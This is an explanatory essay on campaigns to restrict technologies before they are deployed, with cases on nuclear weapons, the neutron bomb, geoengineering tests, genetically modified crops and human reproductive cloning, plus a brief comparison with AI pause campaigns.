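# Campaigns to restrict technologies before they are deployed

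## What an anticipatory campaign is and how it differs from protest against existing weapons

An anticipatory campaign is an organised effort to restrict a technology before it is in use in the place concerned. Some campaigners want a permanent ban, while others want a moratorium (a halt meant to be temporary) or only want a regulator to withhold approval. Since the 1990s, campaigners have tried to stop the cloning of human babies, the growing of genetically modified crops in Europe, and outdoor tests of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. More recently, groups have asked for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems.

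Protest more often starts after a technology is deployed than before. Campaigners against coal power or landmines were trying to remove something that people were already making, selling and relying on, and they could point to the damage. An anticipatory campaign usually has no damage to point to, but it also usually faces fewer people who would lose from a ban.

### The stages of a technology

A technology typically passes through five stages: an idea, laboratory work, a field test, a first product and mass use. The number of people with something to lose grows at each stage. Someone who drops an idea loses almost nothing. Laboratory work brings in grants, equipment and careers. A field test often needs permission, which gives opponents an obvious opportunity to object. A first product brings a seller with money at stake, and mass use adds suppliers, trained staff and customers who rely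 on it.

A campaign's point of intervention is the step it tries to block. Opponents of solar geoengineering have mostly tried to block field tests, while opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe tried to block market approval.

Whether a technology counts as "not yet deployed" depends on the place. In the late 1990s, American farmers were already growing genetically modified crops that most European farmers had never planted. Over the same years, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium, a halt that no law declared. The crops were still a proposal for Europeans while they were on the market in the United States. When a technology is in use abroad, a campaign's supporters can look there for evidence of harm, and its opponents can look for evidence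 that nothing went wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, made the standard argument about timing in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

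Collingridge gave fairly concrete reasons why control gets harder. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken the "control cost". It is high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also described what he called the hedging circle. For example, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late control to constituencies that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

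An anticipatory campaign opposes a technology while it is still easy to stop, but before most of the evidence for stopping it exists. It therefore has to argue from theory, analogy or principle. The lack of evidence hurts some campaigns less than others. For example, people who think that cloning a child is wrong in itself do not need to wait for data on the consequences.

As Genus and Stirling read him, Collingridge wanted people to make decisions in small steps that they could easily reverse, while keeping several technical options open. He did not conclude that society should block technologies early. His dilemma gives campaigners a reason to act early, but it is not evidence that they are right about the harm. Later critics have also found the split between early and late too simple, since much of a technology's shaping happens midway through its development. Two of the campaigns named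 above chose to fight at this middle stage, which includes field tests and market approvals.

### Nuclear weapons in 1958

Anti-nuclear protest is probably the best-known attempt to get rid of a dangerous technology, but it is a poor model for an anticipatory campaign because it opposed weapons that already existed. The British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) officially launched on 17 February 1958, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*. It asked Britain, which had tested its first bomb more than five years earlier, to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

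The United States held 7,345 warheads in 1958, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. American plants built at least 2,619 that year and at least 7,088 the next. These figures are minimums because the department counted only types that have since left service entirely. Only estimates exist for the other two nuclear powers. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 869 Soviet warheads and 22 British ones. Its American figure for the same year is 9,822, about a third above the official count, so its Soviet figure may be unreliable too. The British figure looks about right. The reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a total of about 20 for one early British bomb when its production ended in early 1958, and a handful of much larger bombs entered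 service around the same time.

So CND was asking its own government to give up perhaps two dozen bombs. Everything connected with the bombs made this more than a small request.

To eliminate an existing warhead, a government has to withdraw it, move it under guard, take it apart, store the plutonium and convince its rivals that the warhead is gone. President George H. W. Bush ordered the withdrawal of all American nuclear artillery shells in September 1991, and workers took the last one apart in 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). The plutonium remains even after a warhead is dismantled. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that the United States had kept nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. Other countries' warheads also made disarmament harder, since the Soviet arsenal gave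 Britain a reason to keep its own bombs. From 1958 British forces could also draw on a stock of American weapons, as History in Pieces' *British Nuclear Warheads, 1953-2013* notes, so scrapping the British bombs would not have made those forces non-nuclear.

Protesters against nuclear weapons also faced the organizations that produced them. Britain had begun building plutonium reactors in 1947, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the United States had two competing design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, credits the two laboratories with about 100 warhead types between them. Such laboratories have staff, budgets and a next design in progress, which they can always offer as a fix for the last one's faults. Norris thinks a belief in security through technical superiority helped to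 keep the arms race going, even though the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance.

The American armed services also created demand for nuclear weapons. Norris describes them competing for nuclear roles, writing elaborate war plans and holding exercises around them. In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. A unit with a nuclear mission would lose its job under disarmament. The services and the laboratories were both what later sections call incumbent beneficiaries, bodies that already gain from a technology and would lose from a ban.

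Doctrine may have been the hardest part to change. NATO could not match the tank armies of the Soviet Union and its allies, and it planned to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Anyone who proposed removing those weapons therefore had to say what else would stop the tanks. Norris adds that deterrence was such a flexible idea that officials could use it to justify almost any number of warheads, and no number was ever enough.

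CND did not get what it asked for. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the British arsenal grew to a peak of about 500 warheads in the 1970s, more than twenty times its size at the first march. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and still had 3,748 in September 2023, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains it. Anti-nuclear protest had some effect, and CND claims a share in several treaties, including the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, but that ban left every existing warhead in place. The American Army eventually gave up its nuclear role, which Norris puts down largely to disillusion among officers, who had come to see the weapons as unusable and a burden to guard.

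Protest against a Swedish nuclear bomb in 1960 was anticipatory, while protest against the British bomb was not, because Britain already had one. Sweden had pursued a bomb since the 1940s and was able to build one by the late 1950s, but it had no arsenal, and in 1968 it formally abandoned the programme. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a quick survey of past protest movements, lists several reasons: doubts about the deterrent value of a small arsenal, competition for money with the welfare state, and the risk that the issue would split the ruling party. Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of this outcome by 1 to 15 percentage points, but this follows only a few hours' research on each case, so the figure shows little more than that protest was one cause among several.

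### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is one well-known case, among the established nuclear powers, of a weapon that met mass protest before it was deployed. "Neutron bomb" was the popular name for the enhanced radiation weapon, a small hydrogen warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. The radiation would kill tank crews whose armour shielded them from blast and heat, with less damage to nearby West German towns. Critics replied that generals would be readier to use a less destructive nuclear weapon.

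The neutron weapon's history does not follow the five stages neatly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Samuel Cohen of the RAND Corporation worked out the concept in 1958 and a test succeeded in 1962, but the Pentagon then showed little interest. A neutron warhead served for a few months on an American anti-missile system that closed in 1975. In 1976 the Pentagon asked for two new versions for the European battlefield, a missile warhead and an artillery shell. No neutron weapon was in place in Europe, so the campaign against the new versions was anticipatory there, though not everywhere.

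On 6 June 1977 *The Washington Post* reported that an energy budget included money for the neutron warhead. The report was a trigger event, a publicised event that quickly changes how the public or politicians see a technology, but it involved no accident or new discovery. Newspapers had described the idea as early as 1959, and Congress had debated it openly. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, thought that without the articles the Army would have deployed the warheads and nobody would have noticed. Instead, mass protests followed in Europe, and the Soviet government proposed a draft treaty to outlaw the weapon. In August 1977 Americans favoured building it by 44 to 37 per cent, but in 1978 about 47 per cent were against it.

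President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb on 7 April 1978. CND says that plans for the bomb were shelved because of campaigning, including its own, but a dispute within the alliance and Carter's own unease about the weapon also contributed. Carter wanted European governments to commit to deployment before he committed to production, and they wanted him to go first. Negotiators had a compromise ready by March, but he found its assurances vague and cancelled the meeting that was to announce it. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, a thesis based on declassified documents, concludes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. Protest had surely created some of those disadvantages, both for him and for the allied governments that would not commit first.

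The deferral only put production on hold. *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978) left the "ultimate decision" for later and tied it to Soviet restraint. Carter also ordered new versions of the missile warhead and the shell, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements", so engineers designed warheads that a special component could convert into neutron weapons. There was no statute or treaty, and Carter turned down a Soviet offer of a joint ban. That August he was still telling his national security adviser that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accept it.

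In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan ended a forty-month halt by ordering production of neutron weapons, without asking the allies for any commitment. He kept the finished warheads in storage in the United States, partly because European governments remembered 1978 and already faced a fight over other American missiles. The protesters more or less succeeded if their aim was to keep neutron weapons out of the American arsenal in Western Europe, but not if it was to stop anyone from making them. France also began production in 1982 and cancelled it four years later. Carter could stop the weapon with a short statement because so little depended on it yet, and Reagan could restart it for much the same reason.

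### What AI pause campaigns ask for

Groups such as PauseAI ask for a moratorium on powerful new AI models, mainly because they fear catastrophic harm from systems that do not exist yet. This makes their campaigns anticipatory, although the companies that would build those systems already sell earlier models. Harrison compared the campaigns with the protests against nuclear weapons but noted a large difference. The nuclear protesters could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had produced no comparable event as of 2023. Comparing AI campaigns with earlier ones is mainly useful for judging whether AI now resembles the neutron bomb of 1977, which a president could stop with a statement, or the nuclear arsenals of 1958.

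## Deciding what would count as a lasting restriction

The protesters against the neutron bomb won a halt that ended forty months later. Winning a restriction and keeping it are separate achievements, and a campaign can manage one without the other. A lasting restriction is one that still binds after the technology works, someone stands to profit from it and governments have changed. Five questions help to judge how close a restriction comes to that:

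1. What exactly does it forbid?
2. How binding is it?
3. How long has it held?
4. Has a working technology, a willing investor or a change of government put it to the test?
5. Would the technology have been absent anyway?

Restrictions are often narrower than the people who campaigned for them suggest. President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb but let design work continue. When Harvard researchers gave up SCoPEx, a planned balloon test for solar geoengineering, other scientists were still free to attempt their own experiments.

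How binding a rule is depends partly on who can undo it. A legislature has to vote to repeal a statute, whereas an official can often drop a policy without anyone else's approval. Enforcement matters too. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). Heninger did historical research for the group, which studies how AI might develop.

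How long a restriction has lasted depends on the dates one picks. Heninger describes the United States as building no new nuclear power plants between 1978 and 2023, and admits in a footnote that this is "not quite fair". The 45 years run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Work on the second plant began in 2013, so counting from start to start gives 35 years.

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how a change of government can undo a restriction, although it was not an anticipatory case because the reactors were already running. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided on a slow phase-out. In 2010, under Angela Merkel, new legislation extended the plants' lives, which according to Harrison offered energy companies around €73 billion in extra profits. Merkel reversed course after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and this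 time the decision held under heavy financial pressure. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 even though energy costs had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The decision also outlasted Merkel's time as chancellor, but that was a fairly weak test because the Greens were in the next government.

People easily forget to ask whether the technology would have been absent even without the campaign. In 1971 the US Senate cut off money for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that had already received more than $1 billion from the government. Over 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it, but Harrison left it out of his main cases, noting that technical problems and rapidly rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying.

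### An untested ban

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is binding international law and clearly forbids military bases on the Moon. No country has broken this ban in almost sixty years, but no country has yet been able to build a base of any kind there. This record is therefore very weak evidence of what a government would do if it could build a base and thought a rival was about to.

A ban like this should not count as proof that bans last, but it may still be worth having. It is easy to agree on while nobody stands to lose, and it may discourage people from investing in the banned technology.

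### Working out a campaign's effect

Even a restriction that passes every test may owe little to the people who campaigned for it. A campaign's effect is the probability of the restriction with the campaign minus its probability without the campaign:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{restriction} \mid \text{campaign}) - P(\text{restriction} \mid \text{no campaign})$$

Suppose an agency has to decide whether to approve a new food additive. The safety data are poor, so there is a 40 per cent chance that the agency would refuse even if nobody objected. A campaign raises the chance of refusal to 65 per cent, so its effect is 25 percentage points.

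If 100 agencies in the same position each faced the same campaign, about 65 would refuse the additive, but about 40 would have refused it anyway. The chance that any one refusal happened because of the campaign is therefore 25 in 65, or roughly 38 per cent, assuming that the campaign never provokes an agency into approving. The other 35 agencies would approve the additive, even though the campaigns there raised the chance of refusal by just as much. A single agency's decision therefore does not prove that its campaign had a large effect or that it had none.

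The restriction also needs a date and a duration before anyone can estimate its probability. A campaign might raise the chance of a refusal this year by 25 percentage points without raising the chance that the additive will still be absent from shops in twenty years.

Nobody can observe how likely a restriction would have been without the campaign. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review whose author discloses a donation to the campaign group PauseAI US, explains that most studies find protest and public support together but don't show whether the protests raised support or people protested because support was already there. The review therefore relies on natural experiments. For example, rain keeps some protesters at home for reasons unrelated to local opinion, so researchers can compare towns where it rained with towns where it didn't. This method works for a protest held in hundreds of towns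 on one day, but Europe had only one moratorium on genetically modified crops, so any estimate of what would have happened without the campaign is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Harrison's estimates

Harrison made such judgements for eleven outcomes in his 2023 survey of past protests. These are his figures for the halt to new crop approvals in Europe and for two abandoned geoengineering tests, SCoPEx and the British project SPICE:

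| Outcome | Probability added by protest (percentage points) | Research behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's de facto moratorium on modified crops | 30 to 50 | 70 to 80 hours |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30 to 60 | a few hours |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10 to 30 | a few hours |

He usually did a "shallow dive" of two to four hours per case, but he had studied crops at length for *Go Mobilize* (2023), which also drew on a survey of six expert historians. Despite the extra work, his range for crops is 20 points wide, the same as his range for SPICE. He rated protest as more important for Harvard's SCoPEx test than for SPICE because the Harvard test stopped within weeks of an open letter against it, while the SPICE team also faced a possible conflict of interest over a patent.

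Harrison first defined his measure as 100 per cent minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without protests. In November 2023 a reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this treats the outcome as certain once people protested. An event that happened may still have been unlikely, and protest may not have changed its chances. Heitzig concluded that the figures overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. For the food additive, the original formula gives 100 minus 40, or 60 points, when the true effect is 25 points.

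Harrison agreed the next day and edited the post, which now defines the measure as the difference between the two probabilities. Another reader then took a range such as "5-15%" to be the two probabilities, and Harrison explained that the range expressed his uncertainty about the difference.

The new definition is the right one, but the figures are still hard to check because Harrison gives only the difference between each pair of probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. A difference of 40 points could mean a rise from 5 per cent to 45 or from 55 to 95. He discloses that he has taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit the effect on his work. It seems reasonable to conclude from his estimates that protest probably mattered a good deal to the crop moratorium and to SCoPEx, and less to SPICE. The estimates are not precise enough to show whether it mattered more to the crop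 moratorium or to SCoPEx.

Harrison estimated the effect of protest on the start of the European moratorium and on the cancellation of two experiments. These three estimates concern how restrictions began, and none measures how much protest contributed to keeping a technology out of use for decades.

### The AI Impacts project

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* started from technologies instead of protests. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money, or a government that avoids a weapon only because it might blow up its own soldiers.

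AI Impacts researchers looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose a "promising" example to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers (challenge trials). It also lists eleven "plausible" cases they had not investigated, including modified crops, genetic engineering of humans, airships and dietary restrictions.

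In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, drew general lessons from Heninger's three investigations. He warned that he wrote somewhat more confidently than he felt. He thinks social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when they back up enforceable rules. He expects that if Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with Covid, it would have lost its standing in medicine, which would have hurt it more than a fine. He also thinks scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because their communities are small and a few prestigious members can shift what the rest consider acceptable. Regulators have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful.

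Another of his lessons, that blocking the use of a technology can also slow its development, makes the five questions harder to answer. The cost of nuclear plants at first fell by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants because of regulation and public opposition, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. In geoengineering, opponents say that nobody has shown outdoor experiments to be safe, and Korzekwa replies that the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked the experiments. An earlier restriction may therefore be part of the reason a technology looks too expensive or unproven to have succeeded anyway.

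Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Heninger's case study of geoengineering in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the worldwide benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, for a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But he estimates that a single large country, the actor he thinks most likely to try it, would gain a net of around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the worldwide benefit. Coastal cities would probably do better to build levees, and oil companies would gain little. A gain of $10 billion a year is still large, but a government can forgo it more easily than $1 trillion.

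Heninger concludes in *Muddling Along* that bans on frightening technologies "sometimes work", but only with a concerted effort. He thinks regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it spreading, because copying a working design takes less skill than creating one. He finds that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. That figure doesn't establish how long such pauses normally last, because some are still in force and could end soon or continue much longer. For example, AI Impacts dates the restraint on challenge trials from 1974 and lists it as continuing, so Heninger, writing in 2023, could have observed at most 49 years of it.

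### Why lists of restraint give no success rate

The AI Impacts list includes only technologies that someone held back from. Harrison likewise looked for cases where protest might have helped to restrain a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, made a larger collection for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas says it contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis.

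Even if all 160 entries on the AI Impacts list were genuine successes for campaigners, the list could not show how often campaigns succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. The success rate would be 80 per cent if there had been 200 campaigns in total, but 1 per cent if there had been 16,000. A comment under *What does it take to ban a thing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, as something that humanity had not banned. The AI Impacts list omits it, as the list's own rules require.

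Leaving out failures also weakens lessons about tactics. Harrison observes that the coalitions against modified crops and SCoPEx were both broad, and he cites research finding that diverse protest groups are more likely to succeed. His own cases cannot confirm this, because most failed campaigns may have had broad coalitions too.

Some successes are overlooked too. One of Harrison's readers pointed out, and Harrison agreed, that a technology stopped early tends to look as if it would have failed anyway, and that a short, successful protest is easier to forget than one that drags on for years. To calculate a success rate, a researcher would have to list campaigns before anyone knew their results and then follow all of them.

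The same problem affects the case against restraint. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues that for technologies like AI "proliferation is the default". As Harrison recounts, Suleyman mostly looks at attempts to contain general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that lead to other inventions and spread throughout the economy. A successfully suppressed technology would never have spread that widely, so it could not be in this group. Suleyman also counts the Ottoman Empire's attempt to contain the printing press as a failure, though by his account the empire had no press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

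## Banning an act outright: human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning means making a child who is a genetic copy of another person. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. Dozens of countries have made it illegal, and hardly any government defends it, though campaigners failed to get a world treaty or an American federal law. This looks like the clearest success an anticipatory campaign has had, but it is hard to say how much the laws have done to prevent cloning.

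### How the technique works

In somatic cell nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds almost all of its DNA, with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. The team behind Dolly the sheep, at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, worked in five steps:

1. They took udder cells from an adult ewe and treated them so that they stopped dividing.
2. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg of another ewe.
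3. They put a body cell next to the emptied egg and sent electric pulses through both, which fused the two cells and started the egg developing.
4. They let the fused eggs grow for a few days.
5. They transferred the eggs that had become embryos into the wombs of other ewes.

The team that cloned Dolly started with 434 eggs, according to Oxford University Press' *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*. Vision's *Dolly* reports that 277 eggs fused with a body cell, 29 of those became embryos, and one embryo became a lamb. That is a success rate of about 0.4 per cent per fused egg, or about 3 per cent per embryo. Some accounts, including *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*, wrongly say that all 277 were put into ewes, which makes the step from embryo to lamb look much less reliable than it was.

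A scientist can stop before the fifth step, keep the cloned human embryo in a dish for five or six days, and then extract stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo. This is called research cloning, though its supporters usually call it therapeutic cloning. Supporters hoped to make replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject, because it would carry the patient's own DNA.

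Most of the campaign's trouble came from the choice between two kinds of ban. A law can forbid anyone to create a cloned human embryo, which stops research as well as births, or it can forbid only implantation, which prevents births but allows the research.

### From Dolly to the claims of births

News of Dolly the cloned sheep got out on 23 February 1997, a few days before Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) published *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* in *Nature*. The news was a trigger event and, unlike the newspaper report on the neutron bomb, announced a real discovery. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes governments rushing to ban human cloning or to say that they already had.

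On 4 March President Bill Clinton told every federal agency not to fund human cloning. Congress had already stopped the health department from paying for research that created or destroyed human embryos (Johnson and Williams 2006, *Human Cloning*, a report for Congress). Clinton's order extended the ban on funding human cloning to the rest of the government, but he could only ask private laboratories to hold off.

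International bodies followed quickly. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome that described reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, went further in January 1998. It opened for signature a binding protocol that prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead.

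The protocol took effect in 2001, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, and some did so years later. The Dutch government's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, a list of the parties, shows that Bulgaria ratified in 2006 and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2015. Denmark signed on the first day, but the list gives no ratification date for it.

Meanwhile, several people announced plans to clone a human. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced his in January 1998 but seems never to have started. Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed pregnancies but never announced a birth. The boldest claims came from Clonaid, a company set up by the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. American regulators investigated its laboratory in West Virginia in 2001, the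 laboratory closed, and the company moved to the Bahamas. Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve on 27 December 2002, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children, but it never allowed independent tests.

These claims were almost certainly false. Greely recounts that in the same years, experienced researchers could not get cloned human or monkey embryos to survive beyond a few cell divisions. The claims still helped the campaign because they made a cloned baby seem imminent. Seed's announcement alone prompted a batch of bills in Congress.

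Countries were slow to ban reproductive cloning. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim Chance for Global Cloning Ban* cites a UNESCO count from the early 2000s, which found that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed it. Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in 2001, after a court case over whether a cloned embryo was an "embryo" under existing law, but allowed research cloning under licence. Canada banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2004. The latest count, in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, lists about 46 countries with a formal ban. That list is undated and repeats old estimates that a clone might be born within five or ten years, so the number may well have changed.

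### Who campaigned

There was very little street protest. The campaigners worked mainly through expert panels, parliaments and the press. They agreed on banning the use of cloning to produce babies, but on little else.

Scientists were among the first to ask for a ban. Sixty-three science academies urged the United Nations to outlaw reproductive cloning everywhere but leave research cloning legal, Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The American National Academies took the same position in 2002. They thought the procedure too dangerous for mother and child, and wanted the ban reviewed after five years in case the evidence on safety had changed.

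Catholic bishops and evangelical groups wanted to stop research cloning as well, since they regard an embryo as a human life. Beliefnet's *Conservative Christians Hail Passage of Cloning Ban* (2001) quotes Cardinal William Keeler, who said a ban would show that "we are not merely the victims of technical advance". Some feminists also opposed both kinds of cloning, because every attempt needs women's eggs. According to NIH, the American medical research agency, witnesses at a Senate hearing in March 2003 argued that women would be pressured into giving eggs and that the drugs involved had serious side effects. Some disability groups disliked the idea of parents choosing a child's genes.

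Bioethicists could support a ban without agreeing on the reasons for it. In 2002 President George W. Bush's bioethics council unanimously recommended banning reproductive cloning, but its members did not agree on whether safety was the only objection or which moral objection mattered most.

Such a mixed coalition could hold together because hardly anyone opposed it. No clinic earned money from cloning babies, and no patients depended on it. But universities, biotechnology companies and patients hoping for treatments fought hard to keep research cloning legal. Most were prospective beneficiaries, people who expect to gain from a technology but have not yet done so.

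### The treaty that became a declaration

In December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. By the autumn of 2003 there were two rival proposals. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning that let each country decide about cloning for research.

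Neither proposal came to a vote. On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, Belgium and China voted for the delay, while Costa Rica and the United States voted against it. Supporters of research cloning thus evidently preferred having no treaty yet to risking a total ban. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but by November 2004 delegates had given up on a treaty and started work on a declaration.

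The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 191 members voted in favour. In it, the Assembly asked countries to ban human cloning in every form "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Countries that regard an embryo as a human life can read this as a total ban, while others can continue research. South Africa's delegate called the language deliberately ambiguous.

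Countries' votes on the UN text did not always reflect their positions on a total ban. *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human*, by the lobby group C-Fam, counted the votes in favour as support for a total ban, but Hungary said it voted yes mainly to send a message about the birth of cloned people. Norway voted no because the text lacked consensus, although it had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home.

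Delegates' explanations of their votes, in a United Nations press release, show that they nearly agreed on cloned babies. India was "totally opposed" to reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration. Singapore's delegate said that everyone still agreed on banning reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the original plan. Britain blamed countries that would not tolerate research cloning anywhere, while Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any mention of human life. A treaty banning only the implantation of cloned embryos would probably have passed if the supporters of a total ban had accepted it as a first step. They had a reason to refuse, because it would have removed the most popular part of their case and left them arguing only against research cloning.

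### Two bans that blocked each other in Congress

The same disagreement stopped legislation in the United States. A bill from Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, would have made all human nuclear transfer a crime, with up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of at least $1 million. It would also have banned imports of products made from cloned embryos, which critics said would deny American patients treatments developed abroad. The rival bills would have outlawed implanting cloned embryos but protected research, and some had equally severe penalties. Senator Orrin Hatch's 2005 version, for example, carried up to ten years in prison and barred researchers from growing cloned embryos for more than 14 days.

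| House vote | What it would have banned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001, Greenwood substitute | Cloning babies, but not research | Rejected, 178 to 249 |
| July 2001, Weldon bill | All human nuclear transfer | Passed, 265 to 162 |
| February 2003, Weldon bill | All human nuclear transfer | Passed, 241 to 155 |
| 2007, DeGette bill | Cloning babies, but not research | Rejected, 204 to 213 |

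The July 2001 figures come from Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001), and the 2003 figures from the National Catholic Register's *Senate to Take Up Cloning Ban Amid Continuing Adult Stem Cell Success*. The 2007 figures come from The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a history by opponents of all cloning.

The Senate never voted on either kind of ban. Weldon's supporters could not get his bill to the Senate floor, and the biotechnology industry lobbied against bringing it there. After the House vote in 2001, an industry lobbyist told the reporter Coghill that powerful senators already opposed the bill and that the Senate had stopped a very similar one a few years before.

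Both groups wanted to stop cloned babies, but they could not pass a law against them because Weldon's side considered the narrow ban worse than no ban. Under the narrow ban, scientists could create a cloned embryo but nobody could implant it, so they could only freeze or destroy it. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender said that such a law would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Weldon's supporters also argued that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, somebody would inevitably implant one.

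The other side had little need to compromise, because it could have something close to a ban on cloned babies without giving up cloning research. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed since 1998 that nobody could clone a person without its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Some legal scholars doubt this claim because it depends on treating a cloned embryo as a drug, but the biotechnology industry accepted it and said that a new law was unnecessary.

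Seven states ban all human cloning and ten ban only cloning to produce babies, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, and more than half have no law on cloning. A few of the laws had expiry dates, and Louisiana's lapsed in 2003.

### What scientists can do now

The political debate over human cloning began years before scientists could obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo Suk claimed to have done so in 2004 and 2005, but his university found that he had fabricated the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon was the first to succeed, producing two stem cell lines in 2013 after more than a decade of cloning research that used over 15,000 monkey eggs. A year later the group succeeded with cells from adults, and other laboratories soon repeated the work.

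In January 2018 a Chinese group led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. This was strong evidence that the method could work in humans. According to Futurism's 2026 article *Meat Space*, however, scientists have so far cloned primates from fetal cells but not from adult ones. This is a limitation because most people who might want a clone want a copy of somebody already born.

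A few companies now have a commercial interest in the area. In February 2026 the South Korean firm Clonell Therapeutics announced plans to treat 34 diseases with cells from cloned embryos, which it says it would grow for seven days and never implant. Its press release, *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?*, offers little evidence that the treatments work. Another company, R3 Bio, publicly works on brainless animal "organ sacks" for drug testing, but *MIT Technology Review* reported that its founder had promoted brainless human clones as replacement bodies. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, the company calls any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false".

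So far, the prediction that research cloning would inevitably lead to a cloned baby has not come true. Laboratories have been able to make cloned human embryos for 13 years, and there is no sign that anyone has implanted one.

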